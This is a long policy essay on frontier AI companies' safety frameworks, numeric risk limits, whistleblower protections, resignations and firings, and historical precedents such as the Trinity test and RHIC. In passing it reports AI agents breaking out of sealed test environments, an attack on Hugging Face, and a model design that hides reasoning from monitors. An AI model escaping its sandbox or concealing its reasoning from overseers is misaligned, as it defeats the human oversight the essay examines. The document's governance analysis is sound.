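In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that, during its first year under its policy, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The breach was trivial and the reason sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But Anthropic could change the rule after breaking it, which few people who break rules can do.

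Version 3.0 put more weight on dated goals. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of outside participants in Anthropic's bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic claims to have met such a goal on time, but meeting it is not a condition for training the next model.

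Thresholds have also become harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision was more subjective than it would like. By 10 November, the company had reportedly changed its stock market filing to say that it "has met" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. This claim needs some caution because it comes from Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other reports. If it is right, Anthropic reached the threshold about nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

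### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve policies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

| | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
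| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows that a company copying the best practice already in use on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could borrow established practices such as internal audits and a senior risk officer. Even the best practices score only 39% for analysing risks, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI.

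The scores for safety culture are based on weak evidence. Anthropic earned 50% for risk awareness partly because it promised regular training in information security, which might do little to make an engineer question a dangerous experiment. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75% for protecting staff who speak up, compared with 25% for OpenAI. These scores reflect what the companies have promised, but an engineer deciding whether to report a problem would care more about how the company treated the last person who reported one.

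xAI shows how far a document can differ from conduct. The company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised to share such results. Its draft policy also contained specific limits on hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded in July 2025. The final policy, published the next month, left those limits out. OpenAI scored higher than any other company for finding risks and got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but in 2026 it missed several signs that its agents were breaking out of their tests.

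A detailed policy can also describe safeguards that don't work. The ranking also depends on what evaluators count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at conduct beyond the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the Stelling evaluation, had also helped G42 write the policy that came third. To judge conduct, an outsider would need records of how often safety staff recommended a delay and how often managers overruled them.

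The ranking is also becoming outdated, because Anthropic has replaced the policy that ranked first. In July 2026 an expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies and again put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top. The institute said that even the leaders were retreating from earlier commitments.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is less than the average OpenAI employee received in shares in 2025. The fine may also discourage clear promises, because a company that commits to little is unlikely to violate its framework. The European Union's code of practice handles this problem better by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

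### Dangerous abilities and the probability of harm

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a limit on risk concerns how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A model can cross one without crossing the other.

Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and 1,000 people a year try to use it that way. Its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get the help they want. If each of the ten has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an attack, the yearly risk of an attack is about 1%. Safeguards that stopped 99.9% would cut it to 0.1%. If the model became more popular and 10,000 people tried, the original safeguards would let 100 through, and the risk would rise to about 9.5%. The model has the same ability in all three cases, so it would be on the same side of any capability threshold.

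Several companies define how bad a harm must be before they count it as severe. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such a disaster it would accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for Californian and European law, has a section on how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. But deciding case by case doesn't set a limit unless the company commits to a probability beforehand.

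### Ten per cent and the British limit

Other dangerous industries do have such limits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. HSE normally regards anything above that as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below the limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

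Some AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more within ten years. If p is the yearly risk and stays constant, a 10% risk over ten years means that

(1 − p)^10 = 0.9, so p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

The table compares that figure with HSE's limits.

| HSE limit | Highest yearly risk | How many times higher 1.05% is |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 105 |
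| An accident that kills at least 50 people | 1 in 5,000 | 52 |
| Level that HSE considers broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 10,500 |

The limit for the public is, if anything, too generous for this purpose. HSE designed it for people exposed to a particular hazard, such as those living near a chemical plant. If all 8.2 billion people faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, 820,000 would be expected to die each year. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents, because each person's risk doesn't reflect how much worse it is when many people die at once, but that limit starts at 50 deaths.

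Yet the two numbers in the comparison are based on different amounts of evidence. An engineer can estimate the risk from a chemical plant partly from records of how often valves and pumps fail, and another engineer can check the result. No such records exist for extinction caused by AI, so the 10% is a personal judgement, and an equally well-informed colleague might say 0.1%. The difference is one of degree, since engineers also rely on judgement when they estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened.

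The 10% also covers every AI company and government, whereas a regulator would normally assess one operator at a time. If five companies contributed equally, each would add about 0.21% a year, still 21 times the limit for the public. To meet the limit, a company would have to contribute less than about 1% of the total risk. The risk may also change from year to year. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who gave the estimate, thinks present models pose little danger, so the risk could be within the limit this year and far above it in a later one.

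We therefore can't say that AI research has been measured at 105 times the legal limit, but this doesn't excuse the gap. To stay within the limit for the public, the risk over ten years would have to be below about 0.1%. Suppose a manager is 99% sure that AI poses no danger of extinction, and allows a 1% chance that the true risk is 10%. Her overall estimate is 0.1%, which already reaches the limit. She can't meet the limit just by pointing out that her worried colleagues are guessing. She would need strong evidence that the danger is very small, as the operator of a hazardous plant does.

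Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without using a number. In September 2026, as he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, he said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level" (quoted in Ghaffary). His view carries some weight because he was not always so alarmed. Chivers describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. Christiano did not say what level would be acceptable. Someone who thinks the danger is far above any reasonable limit doesn't need to specify one, but a regulator would, because companies will eventually claim that they have reduced the risk enough.

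### The case against a number

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can measure whether a company has met it. If an estimate depends on dozens of uncertain assumptions, staff under pressure could adjust them until the estimate fell just below the limit. The result would look scientific, and managers might treat it as permission to go ahead.

Experience with simpler numbers supports this objection. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In 2024 the company conceded that it could not confidently predict that margin with its techniques and had relied partly on rough predictions. Microsoft says it describes its thresholds in words for a related reason, to keep them flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing (METR quotes the policy).

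Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on with weaker safeguards. This is a good argument for applying the same limit to every company by law, but a weaker one for having no limit, because the people exposed to the risk are no safer when several companies share responsibility for it.

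Amodei believes the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies build it and how societies govern it. He objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Careful work can surely change the odds, but the same is true of aircraft. Aviation has a numerical limit because designers can reduce the risk, and they use the limit to judge when they have done enough.

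A strict limit could also prevent people from receiving enormous benefits. In Charles Jones's model, someone who expects AI to double human lifespans might rationally accept a much higher risk than HSE would. HSE's limit leaves little room for that trade, so a society that wanted to make it would have to choose a different limit. It could still do so openly, before the companies decided for it. Uncertainty need not prevent this. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, reportedly set a numerical limit for a catastrophe that nobody had ever observed.

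Companies could also start with quantities they can measure. They could set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, or a maximum time for detecting an agent that has left its test environment. None of the twelve policies scored above 10% for measurable limits on safeguards against misuse. A company could publish such limits without settling how likely extinction is, and outside testers could check whether it kept to them.

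## Raising concerns, refusing work and resigning

Outside testers can check a company's limits only when the company lets them in. Employees are there every day, so they are often the first to notice a problem. Whether their warnings help depends on who hears them and what employees lose by speaking up.

### The routes open to an employee

Suppose an engineer reads the logs of a hacking test that should have no internet connection and finds that the agents have been looking for a way out of the test environment. Her options range from mentioning it to a colleague to taking it to a newspaper.

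| Whom she tells | What they can do | What she risks | Where the concern can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Check her evidence and support her | Little, perhaps a name for worrying | Each assumes that somebody else is dealing with it |
| Her manager | Stop the test | A poor review or duller work | The manager has a deadline and thinks the sign is minor |
| An internal safety body | Recommend more testing or safeguards | Her manager may learn who complained | Executives can reject the advice |
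| The board | Delay a release or replace executives | Her standing with the executives she bypassed | Directors depend on those executives for information |
| A regulator | Investigate, and impose a fine where the law allows | Her job, if the law doesn't cover her report | The company may have broken no law |
| The public | Put pressure on the company and on politicians | Her job, her unvested shares and perhaps a lawsuit | Readers can't check her claim, and they lose interest |

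When a researcher is worried about a test, the most powerful people in the company usually know the least about it. A colleague can read the same logs in an afternoon, but a director will probably see only a summary. Safety bodies and boards also do much of their work when a model is due for release, so they have no such occasion to step in during an overnight test. Her best hope is a manager who can switch it off.

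Even when a board uses its greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, the effect may not last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he soon had his job back. The safety of the company's AI was one of the points of contention around that time, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

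The engineer can also refuse to run the next test. She doesn't need anyone's approval to refuse, and refusing works best if her skills are scarce. If only three people can operate the test system and two of them refuse, the test will probably have to wait, whereas if 50 people can operate it, her manager will ask somebody else. American workplace law gives employees a narrow right to refuse tasks that put them in immediate physical danger, but here the danger is mostly to other people.

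### Exit agreements and the first protests

OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the agreements.

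Signing the agreements was a sacrifice only for departing employees who had criticisms, whose knowledge the public most needed. The agreements also made silence hard to interpret, because a former employee who said nothing might have had no worries or might have had $2 million at stake.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, a couple of days after Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced his own departure. The two had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to supervise AI more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. As a senior manager, Leike could raise his concerns directly with the executives, who heard them and disagreed.

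The next month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024), and The Hill reports that six stayed anonymous. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers these employees feared were legal.

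The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against staff who spoke out, and to drop any agreement that banned criticism over risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, and a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it had a record of not releasing products until the necessary safeguards were ready.

Protest did not end these people's careers. Leike and two of the 13, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, appear as Anthropic employees on the July 2026 list of signatories that akrolsmir saved. But a competitor was willing to hire them, and a less prominent engineer might not get such an offer.

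### Protection in December 2026

Company policies are more favorable to critics than OpenAI's old exit terms were, at least on paper. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows anonymous reports. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October 2026 that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

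Such a promise is weak because the employer who makes it also gives the official reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like this was retaliation, and the remaining staff notice that.

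California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, meaning one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm, so an employee who had warned the state about the escaping agents would have had to argue that the same behaviour could later lead to something much worse.

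SB 53 covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models would probably fall outside it. It protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, but not to journalists. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

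No federal law fills the gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply that standard to staff of AI companies. They would only have to reasonably believe the danger exists, and could report it inside or outside the company. Courts have not taken "substantial and specific" to mean catastrophic, so the bill would cover many warnings that SB 53 does not.

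The federal AI whistleblower bill offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the American programme for reporting securities fraud, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect them against retaliation but would not compensate someone who resigned in protest and gave up millions in unvested shares.

Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating its version of the defence bill by early November because a vote to start debate had failed 50–46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

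In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft AI bill in June with its own whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking their FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Lawmakers were also still arguing over what to add to the defence bill. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

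### How signing together lowers the cost

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would start to improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

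The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day and 1,224 by the next, when thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced the full text. More than 1,300 people had signed by September. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's head of safety, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. SpaceX's AI company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

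One early count, which thezvi quotes, compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and Google DeepMind. These are percentages of all staff, including salespeople and recruiters, so they don't show what share of researchers signed.

Signing a letter is less risky when more people sign it. Suppose that a company would dismiss at most two people over a letter, because losing more would disrupt its work. If ten people sign, each has up to a one-in-five chance of losing her job. If 1,000 sign, the chance is at most one in 500. For someone with $1 million in unvested shares, the maximum expected loss falls from $200,000 to $2,000. This assumes that the company chooses whom to dismiss at random. It might single out the organisers, so they still take the greatest risk, but they can protect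 the others by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once.

A joint letter also shows people what their colleagues think. Engineers may each keep their worries to themselves because nobody else seems worried. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at rival laboratories in the United States and China could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

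Fewer than a quarter of the new statement's first-day signatories were anonymous, compared with nearly half for "A Right to Warn". That fits the idea that people feel safer signing alongside many others, but the new statement was also much milder. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "softpedaling". He argued that if bridge engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to slow down.

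OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. Their support gave the request more weight in Washington. It also meant most signatories were publicly agreeing with their employers, so signing was a poor test of whether they could safely disagree.

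### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the statement while working at Anthropic and resigned about six weeks later. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his departure in a long post on X, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In the post, Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

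Coxon expected people to suspect publicity, and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. In his view, no other human activity is as dangerous.

He criticised both companies, saying that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

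If he is right, a warning would stall for different reasons at each company. At OpenAI, the engineer with the worrying logs would have to persuade her manager that the danger was serious, and more evidence could help. At Anthropic, her manager might agree immediately but carry on anyway, for fear of handing the lead to somebody worse, and more evidence might only make the manager more determined to win.

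Coxon saw only parts of two large companies, and Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model suggests that it was less locked into the race than he thought. Still, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly supported much of his account. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, bad news does reach Anthropic's leaders, so the problem there has some other cause.

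According to Nolan, this public support from current staff set Coxon's departure apart from earlier resignations. It also shows that an employee may be able to say something alarming about her company without resigning first, at least if she is senior and her chief executive has said similar things.

### Staying or leaving

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than a memo would have. A week later, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story published in Ya Libnan. The bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof and send government auditors to test products. Reuters linked the growing alarm to Coxon, but the summer's hacking incidents and Amodei's call for a slower pace had also worried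 politicians. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules.

A researcher who resigns can no longer look at new logs. Her knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because companies replace their best models every few months. If her employer then hires somebody less worried, the next person to raise a concern has one fewer ally.

This trade-off changes as more people leave. The twentieth resignation may get much less press coverage than the first, but it can remove just as much expertise. Resigning therefore makes most sense for someone whose departure the press will notice and who has little control over safety. A tester who can halt a dangerous experiment has a much stronger reason to stay.

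Leike took his expertise to Anthropic, so the field did not lose it. Whether the move made the world safer depends on how much his work helped Anthropic and how much OpenAI lost when he left. When he left, he told OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change its culture, which would be hard for people with less authority than he had had.

A researcher can also tell her manager in advance what would make her resign, for example a release that her team had advised against. This gives the company a chance to keep her. Sharing her limit also makes it harder for her to keep finding reasons to stay once it has been crossed.

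### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some people who stay are dismissed. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of the firings. According to that account, OpenAI suspected a leak after a September article reported that its new model, Astra, used a design that improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages.

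The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

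Balesni said that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning visible, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to the researchers' letter in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The researchers addressed the letter to OpenAI's directors and three of its safety and advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They had already lost their jobs by then, and they also published the letter.

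OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had disclosed, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Greenblatt was one of the three people OpenAI had let investigate the Hugging Face attack, so the fact that its staff talked to him proves little. What they told him matters, but even a fair investigator might struggle to find that out if some of the messages have disappeared.

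In April 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on it. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The dismissals could be part of a pattern of punishing critics. But safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so an honest search for leaks would identify more safety researchers. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know how OpenAI treats product engineers who share similar secrets.

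The dismissals may discourage other staff, whatever OpenAI's motive. Wang described the message to those who remain as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and may stop having them. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing individuals by publishing exact rules on what staff may share and with whom. In their letter, the three asked for well-defined procedures of this kind, and OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

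### Secrets and the public interest

Some secrets deserve protection, because a stolen copy of a model's weights could give criminals a powerful hacking tool, and a published training method could help a less careful company catch up. "A Right to Warn" accepts that staff should protect trade secrets.

An employee can often show that a danger is serious without revealing the secret. The engineer with the worrying logs could report that agents tried to leave a sealed test, how often they tried, and what her managers did about it, while leaving out the technical details of the escape.

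The reported design of Astra is a harder case, because the dangerous feature is also the trade secret. Researchers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. If a new design hides some of that reasoning, outsiders need to know something about the design to judge how much it reduces safety, but a competitor could use the same information to copy it.

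When raising a concern means disclosing a secret, it matters most who receives the information. A government expert who must keep it confidential can check the claim without exposing the secret to competitors, and can discover that the employee misunderstood what she saw. A newspaper can't withdraw a secret after printing it. If hundreds of employees know the same secret and each decides alone whether to publish it, the one most eager to publish decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

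That is a good reason to try the authorities first, but it is not a good reason to keep quiet if they ignore a grave danger. Officials may lack the power to act, or may want the dangerous capability for their own country. An employee who then goes public should reveal only what others need to judge the danger. The US Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers who could assess a confidential report, but no federal law yet protects an AI company's employee who reports a danger to them if it involves no lawbreaking.

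## How physicists, biologists and high-hazard industries set their norms

Other professions have had to decide whether dangerous work should go ahead, sometimes before it had harmed anyone. David Robinson recommended the nuclear industry as a model when he left OpenAI, but AI companies could also learn from physics, biology and spaceflight.

| Case | Who judged the danger | Who could stop the work | What happened |
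|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test, 1945 | Physicists working on the bomb | The project's leaders and the US government | The test went ahead and the air did not catch fire |
| Particle collider on Long Island, 1999 | Physicists, some of whom the laboratory chose | The laboratory and its government funders | The collider started in 2000 without a disaster |
| Gene-splicing, 1974–1976 | Molecular biologists | The researchers, then their funders | A pause, then research under safety rules |
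| Making viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Scientists and US officials | The US government, for work it paid for | A three-year funding pause, then case-by-case review |
| Mirror-image bacteria, 2024 | Scientists, including some who had hoped to make them | Researchers and funders | A call not to make them |
| Launch of the space shuttle Challenger, 1986 | Engineers and managers at NASA and a contractor | NASA's managers | The shuttle broke apart and seven people died |
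| Nuclear power and airlines | Companies and regulators | Companies and regulators | Safety improved, largely through lessons from accidents |

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon led the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that the two men feared a German bomb and decided to continue the work while they tried to estimate the risk.

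A nuclear fire can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, quickly concluded that the air would not ignite. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. They divided the energy that hot air would lose as radiation by the energy that fusion would produce, and called the result the safety factor. It stayed above one, so the fire would always die out.

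The evidence was good but incomplete. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily these nuclei fuse, and think ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the test. But Bethe (1946), in an article for other scientists, argued that the bombs were safe "by enormous margins". He reasoned that the particles would have less energy than those physicists already studied in the laboratory, so they were applying their theory in a range they knew. He also argued that the surrounding air would be much cooler than the centre of a star, where the same elements burn slowly instead of exploding. Measurements in the 1950s supported him by showing that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

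Bethe added that any improved bomb would need a detailed new check before its first test. AI companies test each new model, but they have no comparable safety factor. The physicists knew which reaction they feared and could calculate what it would need to continue. Nobody can calculate how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, or how far current models are from that level.

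### Compton's three in a million

In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton told her it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But according to Buck, he would have stopped the project only if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reproduces the passage. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan) misstates the figure as one in three million.

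Bethe denied that there had ever been a three-in-a-million probability of ignition, which he called "simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, agrees in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that no one could derive that figure from the 1946 analysis. But he also notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's story, so Compton probably did say something like it. Bethe's explanation, which Kent heard through a colleague, was that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

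The story is therefore poor evidence about the danger, but it may show what risk one leader of the project thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths, which Compton would have accepted to win a world war. Some AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10%, more than 30,000 times his limit.

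An AI company could follow Compton in choosing a limit before seeing the result, but it should not choose that limit alone and without telling the people at risk, as he seems to have done.

### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had helped start the British bomb project, arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he says fear of a German bomb was his only reason for working on one. By the end of 1944 he knew the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. The museum describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

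In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their predictions were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He says most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's departure also shows how little one resignation can achieve when nobody hears the reason for it. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of spying. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the chief still insisted that he tell no one why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

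AI researchers who say they are racing against somebody less careful have a reason for their work much like Rotblat's. They could write down what would make that reason no longer apply, such as a binding agreement between the leading companies or evidence that rivals are far behind. Otherwise, they too may stay after it has stopped applying. The comparison is limited because Germany's surrender was unmistakable, whereas an AI race has no obvious end and a new rival can always appear.

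### Physicists review their own colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but caused a new scare by mentioning strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of an unusual kind of matter that, in the worst case, could convert the whole Earth into the same matter.

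The laboratory turned to four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* gave theoretical reasons why a dangerous strangelet was very unlikely to exist or to form in the collider. It also noted that cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying the Moon. The physicists saw no reason to delay the collider, but they declined to say how high a risk would be acceptable.

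A second team, led by a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached the same conclusion. CERN's physicists might have had conflicting incentives. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have helped CERN, which would have been a reason to review the risks toughly. But CERN was planning similar experiments, and a finding that such collisions were dangerous would have threatened those too.

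Kent objected to the way both teams described their results. The CERN team calculated that the chance of disaster over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, which sounds tiny. Six billion people were alive, so the expected number of deaths could be as high as

6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120

Kent doubted that any government would have allowed the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. One of the Brookhaven team's more cautious calculations gave an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe, which the team first described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them, and a refined calculation lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

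He also compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste, which allowed at most about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing around five people. An equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 1 in 10^15 per year, and lower still if future generations were counted.

The leader of the CERN team thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His position is more defensible than it sounds, because the resulting 120 expected deaths is an upper limit, not an estimate. As Kent stresses, the real risk may have been zero, and the physicists' main argument was theoretical. Critics also told Kent that his standard ignored the benefits of research and would stop too much of it. Kent replied that benefits might justify a risk but could not make it negligible, as the laboratory had presented it.

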